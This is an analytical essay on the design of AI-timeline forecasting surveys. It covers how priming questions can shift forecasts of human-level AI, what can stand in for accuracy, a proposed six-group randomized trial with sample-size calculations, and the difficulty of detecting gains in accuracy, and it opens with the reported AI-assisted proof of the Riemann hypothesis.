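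In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by around 2050. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came three years after the survey. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, found with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

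This proof does not strictly meet the milestone. The full wording requires AI to take a list of such problems and "solve one without more input from humans", but Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). In other respects the milestone is easier than what happened, because the AI may choose any problem on the list and the survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories *could* build a system to do it within a year. Claude's part in the proof makes it plausible that a laboratory could now do this, but doesn't establish it, because a human guided the work.

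Even a clear success after three years would not prove the forecast wrong, because a 50% date of 2050 leaves some probability for much earlier dates. People may also remember only the tasks that AI achieved early. The same researchers expected it to take 17 years before AI could wire a new house, and its inability to do so yet doesn't make the news. A fair score would count all 39 tasks in the survey at a fixed date, including those AI could not yet do.

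### Why early milestones flatter some primes

Suppose a survey asks whether each of ten AI milestones will arrive within two years. The control group gives every milestone a 30% chance. The other group first answers a priming question that makes AI progress seem faster, and gives every milestone 40%. The prime hasn't helped anyone tell which milestones will come first, so its effect on the Brier score depends only on how many arrive within the two years.

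| Milestones that arrive | Control group's score | Primed group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Lower scores are better, so the prime seems to help when progress is fast and hurt when it is slow. In a fast period like 2023 to 2026, priming respondents with a list of promising research approaches could easily produce better scores than priming them with a list of obstacles, even if it didn't improve their judgment. Telling them to subtract five years from every answer could have the same effect.

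The same push toward faith in rapid technological progress would have worsened the tournament's climate forecasts on hydrogen and carbon removal, which were already too optimistic. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, but the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

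A trial should therefore include questions on which people tend to expect too much progress as well as questions on which they tend to expect too little. It should also compare the primed group with an artificial one, created in the example above by adding ten percentage points to every answer from the control group. If the real primed group scores no better than the artificial one, the prime has shifted the answers without improving respondents' ability to tell likely milestones from unlikely ones.

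Shifting every answer can still be useful if people are biased in one direction, but a bias on near-term benchmarks may not apply to HLMI. Researchers might keep underestimating AI test scores while also underestimating how long the last few human skills will take to automate. Shifting all their dates earlier would then improve their benchmark forecasts but make their HLMI forecasts worse.

### What can stand in for accuracy

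Survey designers have to choose their questions before HLMI arrives, so they need signs of quality they can observe now. Each of these signs can improve while the forecast stays wrong or gets worse.

A prime can make respondents seem more coherent, by bringing the two answer formats into agreement, while making their forecasts less accurate. In 2023, the two formats gave about 2040 and 2057 as the dates by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, and these can't both be right. A question that happened to mention 2060 could pull both groups to 2060. If HLMI then arrived in 2035, both forecasts would be 25 years late. Without the prime, one would have been five years late and the other 22.

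Disagreement between respondents is another warning sign. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski lists, the middle 70% of respondents put the 50% date for HLMI from 7 to 50 years away. Grace and colleagues point out that when answers vary this much, only a few can be close to the truth. The median can still be accurate because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a shared prime can push the errors in the same direction. Suppose five experts would answer 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, with a median of 20. After reading the same list of obstacles, they answer 45, 48, 50, 52 and 55. They now disagree much less, but if HLMI arrives in 20 years, their median has gone from exactly right to 30 years too late.

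Stability on retest means that people give similar answers when asked again. LEAP asked the same question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, about nine months apart. Answers were on the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast. That is a loose standard, since one point separates credit cards from electricity.

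People may also give stable answers because they remember what they said before or refuse to reconsider. AI advanced a great deal in those nine months, so a good forecaster may have had reason to change their forecast. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20, but these changes don't show which group responded better to the news. A retest after two weeks would be a better check on whether respondents had answered at random, because little is likely to have changed, but it wouldn't show whether their forecasts were accurate.

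As a different substitute, the tournament scored how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This skill is useful for studying expert opinion, but people can have it because they know the conventional view, whether or not it is correct.

Accuracy on near-term milestones is the best of these measures because it uses actual outcomes, which is why Sarma and colleagues recommend supporting forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. However, the tournament showed no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk, and in the 2025 survey, near-term accuracy hardly differed between people who gave early HLMI dates and people who gave late ones. A near-term test can identify careless forecasters, but so far it has been little help in deciding which distant forecast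 to believe.

A prime can improve near-term forecasts while making the HLMI forecast worse. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release. A respondent who recalled this after a question about past cases would probably forecast the next benchmark well, but might also wrongly conclude that HLMI must be two years away. A trial therefore needs to record both kinds of forecast and report them separately.

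### A trial with six groups

The trial would randomly assign AI researchers to one of six groups. Researchers in five of the groups would write a short answer before forecasting, and those in the sixth would go straight to the forecasts.

| Group | Task before the forecasts |
|---|---|
| No prime | None |
| Routes | Describe the two most promising ways to reach HLMI |
| Obstacles | Describe the two most serious obstacles to HLMI |
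| Reasons against | Give one reason why HLMI might come much sooner than you expect, and one why it might come much later |
| Past cases | Name two comparable technologies or earlier AI milestones, and say how long they took |
| Unrelated task | Suggest two improvements to the way conferences review papers |

All six groups would then get AI Impacts' definition of HLMI and identical timing questions. The routes group is closest to Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll. Comparing it with the obstacles group would show how much it matters whether people list routes or obstacles. The unrelated task takes about as long as the others, so it would show whether a minute of writing changes forecasts by itself, perhaps because people get tired or become more careful.

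In the "reasons against" task, respondents give reasons in both directions because a date can be too early or too late. None of the instructions should include dates or probabilities, which could anchor respondents. Those in the past-cases group will still come up with numbers of their own, which is unavoidable because their task is meant to make them recall how long past projects took.

Each priming task needs its own page, and respondents shouldn't see the timing questions until they have finished the task. The software can record how long they spend on the page. The analysts should still count everyone in their assigned group, including people who write one word and move on. Otherwise they would be comparing only the conscientious people in the primed groups with everyone in the control group.

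Near-term questions can also influence the HLMI answer, so a random half of each group should answer about HLMI first. That half gives the cleanest estimate of the prime's effect on HLMI dates, and the other half shows whether dating a few benchmarks first changes that effect. The designers should also ask everyone for dates in the fixed-probabilities format, because mixing in the other format would add a large difference unrelated to the primes.

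### How many people the trial needs

The number of respondents needed depends on how much they disagree and how small an effect the designers want to detect. Forecasts are easier to analyze as logarithms of the number of years until the forecast date, because a change from 10 to 12 years then counts as much as a change from 50 to 60. Logarithms also suit the data better, since the raw answers have a long tail of distant dates.

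Adamczewski's figures give the spread. For the 50% date of HLMI in 2023, the 15th percentile of the answers was 7 years and the 85th was 50. In a normal distribution, those percentiles are 2.07 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation in log years is:

σ = ln(50/7) / 2.07 = 0.95

The number of people needed in each group, for a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is:

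*n* = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in log years. A prime that lengthens every forecast by 20% has *d* = ln(1.2) = 0.18, and testing for it requires about 430 people per group. The next table gives the group sizes for other effects.

| Increase in forecasts | Effect on a forecast of 20 years | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | 1,560 |
| 20% | 24 years | 430 |
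| 50% | 30 years | 86 |
| 100% | 40 years | 30 |

The same numbers apply to equally large shifts toward earlier dates, such as from 24 years to 20. With 85 people in each of two groups, Müller and Bostrom could have reliably detected only a shift of at least about 50%, assuming their respondents disagreed as much as the 2023 sample did. They would easily have noticed a prime that doubled the forecast, as the difference in answer format did in 2023, but they would probably have missed a shift of three or four years.

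Six groups of 430 would require 2,580 people, slightly fewer than answered the whole 2023 AI Impacts survey. That survey got replies from 15% of the working addresses it contacted, so a trial with the same response rate would need about 17,200 addresses. Paying each respondent the $50 AI Impacts offered would cost $129,000, which is expensive, but AI Impacts has already run a survey on this scale.

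Testing five tasks against the same control group also gives five chances of a false positive. A simple correction lowers the significance level for each comparison from 5% to 1%, which raises the required sample to about 630 people per group and 3,800 in all. Alternatively, the study could keep only the routes, obstacles and no-prime groups, which would be enough to test whether listing routes rather than obstacles changes the date people give.

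Recontacting people who have answered the same timing question before would reduce the required sample more. If their old and new answers, in log years, had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the old answers would cut the number needed from 430 per group to about 220. The old answers should come from an earlier survey, because people asked for a date both before and after a priming task in the same sitting may want to appear consistent.

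In 2023, AI Impacts recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference to its analysis. It would make a large difference to an average of log years, where four such answers in a group of 430 would lengthen the average forecast by about 15%, nearly as much as the effect the trial is designed to detect. A test based on the ranking of the answers avoids this problem, because "never" simply ranks last, and requires only about 5% more people.

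Longer reflection would be much harder to test this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up to the tournament with 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. With 11 people in each group, a trial of HLMI dates could reliably detect a change only if the forecast at least tripled.

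### Why a gain in accuracy is harder to detect

Adding respondents makes it easier to see whether priming changes forecasts, but helps much less in showing whether it improves them. If 430 people each forecast the same ten milestones, the trial collects 4,300 forecasts but only ten outcomes. If those milestones happen to arrive early, the group that forecast earlier dates will score better by luck, and another thousand respondents would only make the estimate of its lead more precise.

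Suppose the control group gives every milestone a 40% chance, the primed group gives 50%, and half of all such milestones arrive in the long run. The prime has then corrected a real bias. It improves the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.25 for each milestone that arrives and worsens it from 0.16 to 0.25 for each one that doesn't. The gains of 0.11 and losses of 0.09 nearly cancel, so the average improvement is 0.01.

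The difference in scores varies from one question to the next with a standard deviation of 0.10, ten times the average gain. An 80% chance of detecting that gain therefore requires:

(2.8 × 0.10 / 0.01)² ≈ 780 questions

This assumes that the outcomes are independent, but a single new model can raise the scores on a dozen AI benchmarks in one day, so the true requirement would be higher. With the 38 tournament questions that had been resolved by 2025, a trial could reliably detect only an improvement of about 0.045. The Good Judgment Project's training improved scores by less than half as much.

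The designers can learn more from the same respondents by spreading them over more questions. If each of the 430 people in a group answered ten questions drawn at random from a pool of 100, every question would still get about 43 answers from each group. The pool should include subjects other than AI, so that a single burst of progress doesn't decide the result. Asking for quantities, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, would also help, because a numerical outcome shows how far off a forecast was, not just whether an event happened.

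A prime that helped people tell likely milestones from unlikely ones would be easier to detect than one that raised every probability. Suppose the control group gives every milestone 50%, and the prime moves each forecast by ten percentage points, in the right direction on 70% of the questions and the wrong direction on the rest. The Brier score then improves by 0.03 on average. Detecting that would take about 73 independent questions, roughly twice as many as the tournament had resolved after three years.
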